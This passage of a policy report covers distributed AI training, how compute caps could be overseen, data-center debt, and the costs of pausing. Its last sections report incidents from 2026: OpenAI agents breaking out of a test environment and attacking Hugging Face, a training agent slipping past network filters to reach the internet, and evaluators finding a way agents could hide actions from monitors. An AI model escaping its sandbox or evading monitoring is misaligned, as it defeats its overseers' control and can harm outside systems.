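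| Mid-sized data centers | A test with 12 billion weights in four US regions | Far below the frontier | About 1.5 times the compute with eight sites | Unclear |
| Computers on the internet | Covenant-72B | About 1/200 of a frontier run | Perhaps six times the compute with 10,000 participants | Grew 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025 |

### Exchanging data less often

In an ordinary training run, the chips have to wait for each other after every batch of data, so one broken chip can stall the whole run. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated a run on 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, or one failure every 13 seconds across the system. Even with software that worked around broken chips, the system spent only 40% of its time on useful work. Dividing the chips into 16 loosely connected groups raised this to 86%. Developers therefore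 have a reason to connect chips more loosely even within a single campus.

The best-known way to do this is DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a set number of steps. It then sends out the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now. In simplified form, the sites update the shared model like this:

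New weights = old weights − step size × average of (old weights − each site's weights)

Every site then continues training from the new weights. According to Epoch AI, the inventors could run up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cut data traffic 500-fold.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and this does more harm as the number of sites grows. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase cost as much again, the penalty would be:

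Extra compute factor ≈ 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

For 10,000 sites this gives a factor of six, but the formula extends a trend measured on eight sites or fewer.

### Large campuses joined by fiber

Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In May 2025, Nvidia tested a much longer link by training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

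Microsoft built a network linking its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, according to its announcement, *Infinite scale* (2025). The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Light in a fiber covers that distance in about six milliseconds, a negligible delay if the sites exchange updates every five seconds. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name a training run that used both sites.

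Epoch AI estimated that the fiber and switches to connect 23 sites for a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers.

Power is the main reason to use several sites. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* projects that the largest training runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Colossus 2 has about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power today. A study that Epoch AI cites found that the existing US grid could support 76 gigawatts of new data centers if those data centers cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That spare capacity is spread across the country, so a developer could use much more of it with several sites than with one.

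*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that power and cooling limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect them across regions. But a single site can hold more than 100,000 chips. Colossus 2 has at least 440,000 processors on one campus.

Individual campuses are also getting bigger. Epoch AI expected companies to build sites of up to about a gigawatt each and to connect several of them for training runs above 10 gigawatts. OpenAI has since leased the Ohio campus planned around 10 gigawatts of new power. Developers will probably both build giant campuses and connect them.

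### Many mid-sized data centers

Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centers can often provide that speed. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization, and in Google's tests, models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Training a model with 671 billion weights would require sending 56 times as much data in each exchange, so the four-region run doesn't show that the same links could support frontier training.

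Matching the compute at Colossus 2 would take about 37 facilities of 40 megawatts each. The formula above implies that if these facilities exchanged updates only occasionally, a training run would need about twice as much compute for the same result. Fast fiber would avoid most of that loss, but the owner would still have to build and maintain dozens of sites. Companies have little reason to do this unless limits on site size force them to.

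Smaller runs don't need to be split up. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion weights on 11 Nvidia racks. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned total at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months. That is less than 3% of the compute used in a recent frontier run but nearly three times the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If each rack draws about 140 kilowatts, as the racks at Fairwater do, the 11 racks need about 1.5 megawatts.

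Marin is an extremely open project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) links to a live view of the run and a public prediction of the model's performance. But a satellite search would be very unlikely to find a secret run of this size, even if all its chips were in one room.

### Computers joined over the internet

The largest known run over ordinary internet connections is much smaller than Marin's. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A standard approximation gives the compute:

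Training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens ≈ 6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did slightly worse on most of the other tests. LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B used about half as much training data to roughly match a model more than two years old.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave the run, and a blockchain system rewarded participants for useful work. But each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, far more than a home computer has. Eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so even the smallest participant would have exceeded MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored chips.

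Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But by the same approximation, Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, an earlier internet run with 40 billion weights.

Finding enough chips may be harder than connecting them. Folding@home, which simulates proteins and is the largest volunteer computing project so far, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that those GPUs could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a fifth of the compute of a recent frontier run.

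Bitcoin is a more optimistic comparison. Its network includes about $30 billion of equipment, roughly the cost of a gigawatt AI campus. Bitcoin mining machines can't train AI models, but they show how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them. From these two examples, Epoch AI estimates that decentralized training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but it still doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

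### Reinforcement learning on scattered chips

After the main phase of training, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and the machines that do it don't have to exchange updates with each other. They receive a copy of the weights and send back text. Epoch AI notes that the copy can often be two to five updates out of date, so a slow connection matters much less.

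In a run called INTELLECT-2, the startup Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts for a model with 32 billion weights. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights, so a rule that counted only the updates would have missed 80% of the compute. To count the rest, a regulator would need the developer's records, because generating attempts looks much like serving customers. Although Prime Intellect specializes in decentralized training, it chose a centralized setting for the larger INTELLECT-3.

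### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put AI chips on satellites, where solar panels can get almost constant sunlight. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100. That same month, Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites.

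A gigawatt of computing in orbit would require about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels at 30% efficiency. Governments would almost certainly notice the many launches needed, and they could inspect the chips before launch. After that, inspectors would have to rely on remote monitoring and the operator's records.

### Oversight of scattered training

Joined campuses cause the fewest problems for oversight, because each is still visible from outside and a single company can account for what runs on all of them. A regulator would have to add up compute by training run or by owner instead of by site.

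Stopping such a run could be harder. In Google's simulations with eight or more groups of chips, training ran at least 99% of the time despite constant hardware failures. A run designed this way could continue after a government disconnected one campus or a rival attacked it. A halt order would have to bind the developer and cover every site.

A regulator can't rely on size to find mid-sized data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make distributed training possible to monitor again. Spreading chips across sites doesn't reduce the number a developer needs, and usually increases that number because training becomes less efficient, so purchase records remain useful. More sites also mean more technicians and landlords who might report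 a violation. The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so their records would cover many of the mid-sized sites that satellite searches miss.

Limiting the data traffic between groups of chips looks less promising than it did a few years ago. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. It warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. This seems too pessimistic for runs that need several gigawatts, since their power plants and cooling equipment would be hard to hide. The warning is more plausible for runs at a low fixed compute threshold, which already fit in a small data center.

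Open training runs over the internet are easy to find but may have no single owner to regulate. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, so a government could have pressured that company or the project's organizers. Participants in other countries might then have restarted the run with a different service. Compute governance is possible because training depends on large data centers, and some researchers hope to weaken that dependence. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, so that networks of smaller groups could train capable models.

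Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate by monitoring large data centers. This matters much sooner for a strict treaty than for a rule about frontier models. If the compute used in training runs over the internet resumed growing 20-fold a year from the level of Covenant-72B, it would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about three months and California's reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 21 months.

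## Sunk investment and the cost of stopping

Any cap or pause strict enough to matter would leave some companies with chips that earn less than planned. Opponents can argue that the industry has already spent too much to stop. Taken literally, this is the sunk cost fallacy, but a related argument is sounder.

### What the argument gets right

The money spent on a data center is gone whether or not the chips run, so it shouldn't affect the choice between running them and switching them off. The owner should compare what happens next in each case:

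Cost of an idle year = revenue lost − running costs saved

This formula does not include the purchase price. Suppose two companies own identical sites, one bought for $32 billion and the other out of bankruptcy for $10 billion. An idle year costs both companies the same, because they lose the same revenue.

However, the first company may have borrowed most of its $32 billion, and its lenders still expect payment. If it defaults, the loss spreads to people who own none of the chips. Debts and contracts therefore determine who loses and how much disruption follows. Much of the damage is a transfer, since a tenant that stops paying rent saves what the landlord loses. A government order might release some tenants from their contracts, depending on the wording, but that would only shift the loss to someone else. The loss to the economy as a whole is the work the chips would have done.

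The losers from a pause would also know who they were and roughly how much they would lose, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against it. A pause might protect far more people, but none of them can put a figure on the benefit.

### From cash to borrowing

Until 2026, the largest companies could pay for their data centers mostly with cash from their existing businesses. Epoch AI found that between mid-2023 and early 2026, operating cash flow at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 23% a year, while their spending on property and equipment grew about 70% a year. At those rates, spending would pass operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Depending on the starting date used to fit the cash flow trend, this could happen as early as the second quarter or as late as the fourth.

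The five companies' combined capital spending has very probably overtaken their combined operating cash. Moltzen (2026), in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, calculates that operating cash in the third quarter fell short of capital spending by roughly $35 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $5.4 billion at Oracle. Fitzgerald reports that Meta had a shortfall too. Microsoft would have needed a surplus of about $50 billion to offset the other four.

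Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reports that Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion in a year. It was still positive in the twelve months to March 2026, at $1.2 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

These companies are still profitable because they pay for chips at once but deduct the cost from profits over several years. Amazon, for example, earned $20.7 billion in the third quarter. But they still need the cash up front. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports. In early November, ServerNews' *Четыре крупнейших гиперскейлера займут ещё $131 млрд на развитие ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) described plans by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to raise over $131 billion more, including an $80 billion credit line for Amazon.

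The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, first examined this borrowing closely in its November 2026 report on financial stability. The table gives the report's main figures, as cited in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

| Obligation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, by October | Over $680 billion |
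| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | Over $1.1 trillion |
| Leases the seven companies have signed but not yet begun | Over $1 trillion |
| Guarantees and contract commitments of the seven companies | Over $2 trillion |
| Exposure of the largest US banks | Close to $1 trillion |

The first figure is about five times the total for 2023. The amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some obligations twice. The fourth row consists of take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses the service, and residual value guarantees, under which a company makes up the difference if chips or buildings are worth less than expected. Many of the guarantees will cost nothing if demand for AI holds up, but a long pause could trigger a lot of them at once.

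EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a similar Bank of England estimate for the hyperscalers of just over $4 trillion, including their debt. Both central banks' totals count payments due many years from now at full value, so they overstate what the companies owe in today's money.

The buildout also supports demand in the wider economy. Epoch AI attributes 1.4% of GDP to AI computing investment. If it all stopped, American output would fall by less than 1.4%, because much of the hardware is imported. A freeze on new chips would directly reduce this investment, but a ban on large training runs would not, because the figure counts new purchases, however the chips are used.

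### Who would take the losses

The hyperscalers would lose first on the chips they own, but most can afford it. Rijo (2026), in *AI's debt bill*, reports that Meta has sold bonds that run to 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year note. Google expects its servers to last six years, so it could still be paying for today's chips decades after scrapping them. But investors in these bonds have a claim on the whole company, and Meta could still sell advertisements during a pause.

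Oracle is in a weaker position. It agreed to pay 8.65% on notes due in 2046, compared with 7.35% for Meta's notes due the same year. Moltzen also tracks the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a company fails to repay its debt. At the end of November, five years of protection on $10 million of Oracle's debt cost about $1 million up front plus $100,000 a year. In July 2024, a buyer received $260,000 up front. The same protection on the cloud company CoreWeave cost $2.3 million up front plus $500,000 a year. Lenders evidently see some risk of default at both companies even without any government limit on AI.

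SoftBank is exposed mainly through unfinished sites, including the Ohio campus, where Nvidia's guarantees would cover part of the loss. Other chip makers have taken on similar risks. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) explains that chip makers can guarantee the resale value of chips so that smaller companies can borrow against them.

Developers owe money for compute they haven't used yet. According to its public offering prospectus, Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to compute. At least $110 billion of that will go to Amazon by April 2036, however much Anthropic uses. The total is about eight times Anthropic's annualized revenue as of May 2026. Anthropic is therefore counting on growth, and a cap that slowed it could hurt the company even if all its existing models stayed in service.

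Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows how one such deal divides the risk. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys racks of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which helps produce the chips, could take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds would go first to the senior lenders, who put up $30 billion, and Broadcom would cover most of any shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders, who put up the other $4.5 billion, would get whatever was left. They earn 8.5% interest for taking this risk, while most of the senior lenders earn 5.75%.

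Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for 40% of that, or $13.8 billion. The junior lenders would lose everything, and Broadcom would owe the senior lenders $16.2 billion. The actual sums would be smaller, because the lenders release the money in stages and Anthropic repays it along the way.

In an ordinary default, another developer might pay well for the racks. But a pause would affect every developer, so rent and resale value could collapse together. Some companies would also face several claims at once. Google, for example, partly guarantees the rent on five data centers for Anthropic that have $15.2 billion of debt.

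Some of the losses would reach ordinary savers. EconoTimes reports that the Federal Reserve counts pension funds, insurers and mutual funds among those that could lose money if the investment cycle reversed. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskiest debt. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reports. Announcing a pause could therefore hurt even companies with little at stake, because investors might not be able to tell them from heavily exposed ones.

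### A gigawatt site standing idle for a year

Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. If overhead adds 20% to the IT power, a gigawatt of facility power costs about $32 billion, slightly more than the usual round figure of $30 billion.

Owners rarely publish the revenue of a single site, so this example uses write-offs instead, meaning the value that the equipment loses in the owner's accounts each year. A site has to earn at least that much on top of its running costs to be worth building. The example assumes that two thirds of the cost is chips and other computing equipment, written off over five years, and that the rest lasts for twenty:

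Computing equipment: $32 billion × 2/3 ÷ 5 years ≈ $4.3 billion a year

Everything else: $32 billion × 1/3 ÷ 20 years ≈ $0.5 billion a year

An idle year therefore costs about $4.8 billion, or $13 million a day, before interest and lost profit. This assumes that idle chips lose value as fast as busy ones, which is reasonable if chips lose value mainly because better ones come out, but overstates the cost if they wear out from use.

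Changing the assumptions makes a considerable difference:

| Assumptions | Cost of an idle year |
|---|---|
| As above | $4.8 billion |
| Computing equipment lasts six years, as Google assumes | $4.1 billion |
| Computing equipment lasts three years | $7.6 billion |
| The site costs $50 billion | $7.5 billion |
| As in the first row, but with a return for investors | $6.5 billion |

The $50 billion figure is the top of the range Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave, according to The Information. The last row replaces the write-offs with yearly charges of 24% on computing equipment and 13% on buildings, taken from an Epoch AI cost model. Those charges cover loss of value and the cost of capital, using the model's own assumptions about how long the equipment and buildings last.

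Switching the site off would save electricity worth about $500 million a year at the prices and typical load in Epoch AI's model, only a tenth of the write-offs. Minimum payments to the utility could cancel much of that saving.

The lost revenue could be far larger than the write-offs. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and its annualized revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026. That is about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, even though much of the capacity was used for research, which earns nothing directly. The owner of the chips would receive only part of this, since OpenAI also pays its staff and other suppliers.

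Costs of this size look smaller when compared with the industry's spending. By the same method, idling the five largest sites, with about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, would cost about $26 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on capital projects in about 11 days. Switching off all of the world's AI chips would cost roughly $220 billion a year, or about 0.2% of world economic output, if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, and more if they were less efficient. This estimate excludes the losses to AI users, which would be large in a full shutdown.

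### A cap on training that lets inference continue

Few proposals would shut down whole data centers. Under a cap on training runs, a gigawatt site could keep serving customers. If its owner divided the site's compute as OpenAI divided its own in 2025, half would go to inference and half to research and development, including about a twentieth of the total for final training runs.

| Rule | Chips left idle | Write-offs on idle equipment |
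|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | 100% | $4.8 billion |
| Ban on all research and development | 50% | $2.4 billion |
| Ban on final training runs only | 5% | $240 million |
| Either ban, with the freed chips moved to inference | Few | Little, but rental prices might fall |

The last row is the most realistic while demand for compute exceeds supply. Epoch AI found that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, although chips normally become about 30% more cost-effective each year. In such a market, an owner with spare chips could easily rent them out.

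If every developer moved its research chips to inference at once, rental prices for compute would probably fall but not collapse. The five largest developers had 38–51% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. If they all divided it between research and development and other uses as OpenAI did, a ban on research and development would free 19–26% of the world's compute. The compute available for other uses would grow by a quarter to a third, about as much as two or three months of normal growth adds.

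In its first year, then, a training cap would cost data center owners far less than a shutdown would. The cost after that depends on how much of their growth comes from better models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, and it might not have risen as much if the company had offered only the previous year's models. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that AI companies' valuations depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. A cap could leave current income intact and still remove much of the growth that shareholders have paid for. Lenders would usually mind less, because they need steady payments rather than growth.

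Companies that lose money on their current products would have more to fear. Meta's AI assistant, Muse, takes a lot of compute to run. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as expecting to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once it has enough revenue. A ban on research into more efficient algorithms, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would quite possibly prevent that improvement, while a limit on the largest training runs might not.

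### Reasons the stake could shrink

Chips lose value quickly, so a company has much less to lose from shutting down an old site than a new one. Under the assumptions above, the $32 billion site would be worth $22 billion in its owner's accounts after two years and $8 billion after five. A government could restrict only new purchases and let owners keep using their existing chips. Within a few years, the owners would have little unrecovered investment left to lose.

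Without such a restriction, owners keep buying new chips. If spending continues to grow by 70% a year, the total value companies have yet to write off will eventually grow at about the same rate. Delaying a cap by a year would then put about 70% more money at risk.

A limit on new training could also protect the value of existing models. A model earns money until a better one replaces it, and its developer then has to pay for a successor. If no company could train a successor, each model would have longer to earn back its cost, and developers would spend less on research. A limit on chip production would similarly protect the value of existing chips. At the usual rate of improvement, the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 40% in two years, so owners of older chips would benefit if chips stopped improving.

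This argument is fairly strong for the companies with the best models and the most chips, but it won't persuade a developer that hopes to overtake them. Customers would probably pay higher prices.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Spending on AI could also fall without any policy to limit it. On November 5, 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about how companies would finance the buildout and whether it would pay off. The prospect of political limits was already affecting share prices too, because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction.

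Companies may keep spending even when their share prices fall. At the end of October, Amazon and Google both told investors that they would increase capital spending in 2027, though this was before the worst day of the sell-off and they may have changed their plans since. Companies could also still borrow. Moltzen reports that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and another €15 billion between October 29 and November 5, though at higher interest rates than they paid a few years ago. Old debts are also unlikely to force a halt soon, because the large bonds that Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon must repay in the first half of 2027 total only $9.5 billion.

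The sell-off is good evidence that investors can lose confidence in AI companies quickly, but so far weak evidence that the buildout will shrink.

### Would a bust help?

A mild bust would probably make a cap easier to adopt. Chips without customers earn nothing, so their owners would give up little by leaving them off. A company that had already stopped building would lose almost nothing from a freeze on new sites.

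The chips would still exist, however. The Federal Reserve compares the buildout with the broadband boom that began in the 1990s. When that boom ended, Global Crossing and other network companies went bankrupt, but their fiber stayed in the ground and new owners got it cheaply. Bankrupt data center companies might likewise sell their chips to anyone who would pay, perhaps in small lots. Inspectors would then have more owners to track, and smaller developers could afford larger training runs.

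A severe bust would be more likely to bring calls for a rescue. The Federal Reserve describes the banking system as sound and says the largest technology companies may be able to absorb losses from weaker partners. If those companies absorbed the losses, governments could leave them to shareholders. But if banks, insurers and pension funds also lost heavily, the pressure to help would be hard to resist, as it was in the 2008 banking crisis.

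A government that had lent money to data center owners would have a reason to oppose a pause, because it would want their sites to earn enough to repay it. But it could also attach conditions to its loans. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, it made the chief executive step down. Data center owners in similar trouble could hardly refuse to register their chips or admit inspectors. These conditions would probably be easier to impose than limits on training, because they wouldn't reduce the income that repays the loans.

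## Government backing, lobbying and the evidence from actual halts

Even before any bust, the US government is backing data centers with land, faster permits and loans, so officials who limited AI training would be restricting something they had promoted. Even so, in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

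### Permits, land and loans

Presidents of both parties have supported the buildout. In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land where companies could build gigawatt-scale AI data centers. President Trump replaced that policy in July with Executive Order 14318, which speeds up environmental reviews and also offers federal land. It defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data. Projects can qualify for help that may include loans, grants and tax incentives if their sponsors commit at least $500 million.

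Federal agencies therefore already have a working definition of a large AI site, based on power. Trump's order doesn't require applicants to report how many chips they will install, but a later administration could make reporting that number a condition of the same benefits.

In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for AI data centers. OpenAI plans to build a campus at another of the department's former nuclear sites, in Ohio. In February 2026 Japan agreed to finance a gas plant there, costing about $33 billion, under its trade deal with the United States. The deal gives the US government half of each project's cash flow until Japan recovers its money, and 90% after that. If a compute cap left the campus empty, the government could lose income, although the plant might sell its power to other customers.

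Other federal investments are small compared with the industry's own spending. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for 20 years. The government also acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but Intel makes few of the chips in AI data centers.

This support has political limits. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the financing of chips. After a public backlash, OpenAI said it wasn't seeking guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

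### Taxes and the military

A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year, so the federal government initially collects less corporate tax from a new data center than it would under ordinary accounting. Computing equipment accounts for about $21 billion of the $32 billion site in the earlier example, which makes the deduction worth about $4.5 billion at the 21% corporate rate. The company would have received most of that tax saving anyway over the following years.

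Local governments benefit sooner. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest groups of data centers, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year from them, much of it through a tax on computer equipment. The tax depends on the equipment's value, not what it computes, so a limit on training runs would hardly affect the revenue. A freeze on new chips would reduce the county's income within a few years as the old ones lost value.

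The military is a small customer with a lot of influence. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The combined maximum is $800 million, which the four largest cloud companies spend on capital projects in about eight hours. But generals who rely on AI models would probably ask for an exemption from any cap, especially for classified work.

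### The argument from China

The most influential argument for federal support is that the United States is in a contest with China that the country with the most compute will win. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI and calls for more data centers, chip factories and power plants. Trump made the same argument after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because "we're leading China by a lot" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

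This objection is reasonable against an American cap that China doesn't share, but weaker against a mutual one. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and a freeze on both countries' stocks would preserve that lead. American officials could still oppose a freeze because they hope for a larger lead or think China might cheat.

Rivalry with China makes some kinds of monitoring more popular in Washington. The Action Plan recommends exploring location checks on advanced chips, much like those in the Chip Security Act, to keep the chips out of countries of concern. American companies would find it harder to accept similar checks on chips at home, because the checks couldn't be presented as a measure against China.

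### Election money

The AI industry has also put money into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a national AI law that would override stricter state laws, and it supports candidates from both parties.

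The group first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's law on frontier models and was running for Congress. Some of its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software US immigration agents use. This suggests the group didn't expect to win votes by defending AI companies.

Meta put $65 million into its own super PACs, mainly for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The companies don't all lobby for the same policies, but the donors who want lighter rules have spent more.

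These sums are small compared with what a cap could cost. An idle gigawatt site loses about $13 million a day in write-offs, so $125 million is less than ten days of its losses. Even a slim chance of preventing a long shutdown would justify the donation financially.

It is hard to tell what the money achieved, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by backing candidates who were likely to win anyway. The new Congress, with Democrats in control of both houses, will probably be less friendly to the buildout than the old one. Lobbying had already failed on one important vote in July 2025, when the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill by 99 to 1. The industry may have more influence over rules for frontier models, which few voters follow closely.

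### OpenAI's August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that, although smaller runs continued.

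*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause was OpenAI's first in AI development over safety concerns. Other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's internal safety policy had committed it to pausing development of a model with critical hacking abilities, so the policy probably had some effect. But the company announced at the same time that it was rewriting the policy (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), and outsiders can't rely on a commitment that a company can change by itself.

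OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Experts told Forlini that the compute used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. The new safeguards will add ongoing costs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

Its main rival, Anthropic, didn't join in. Days before the announcement, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping", and that both were preparing to go public.

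### The September pause

*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown in early September. Chief executive Sam Altman then told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI's next pause began before any joint plan existed, and its immediate cause was a security failure.

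On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The company announced the pause on September 25 and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident.

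ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running while the company paused frontier model training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI would begin a new run instead of restarting the affected one. OpenAI has not put a figure on the loss of the work done in that run.

OpenAI's data centers almost certainly kept running. The company was so short of compute in early September that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, Siddiqui reports, so it had an obvious use for spare chips. Some research clusters may still have stood partly idle, because engineers can't always move customers onto them within days.

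A rough upper estimate of the cost of idle chips is possible. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute for research and development. If all of that half had stood idle for 11 days, the write-offs would have been about $140 million:

1.9 GW × 0.5 × $13 million per GW per day × 11 days ≈ $136 million

OpenAI's capacity has grown since then, but the pause covered only its most capable models. At the revenue it reported in February, OpenAI takes in that much in about two days.

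OpenAI used the pause to test its defenses by having teams of AI agents try to break out. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed. In a separate review, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a way that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

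Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reports that Anthropic also cut back after security incidents of its own, moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing nonessential training. The two competitors made these decisions separately, and neither had a way to check what the other was doing.

### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

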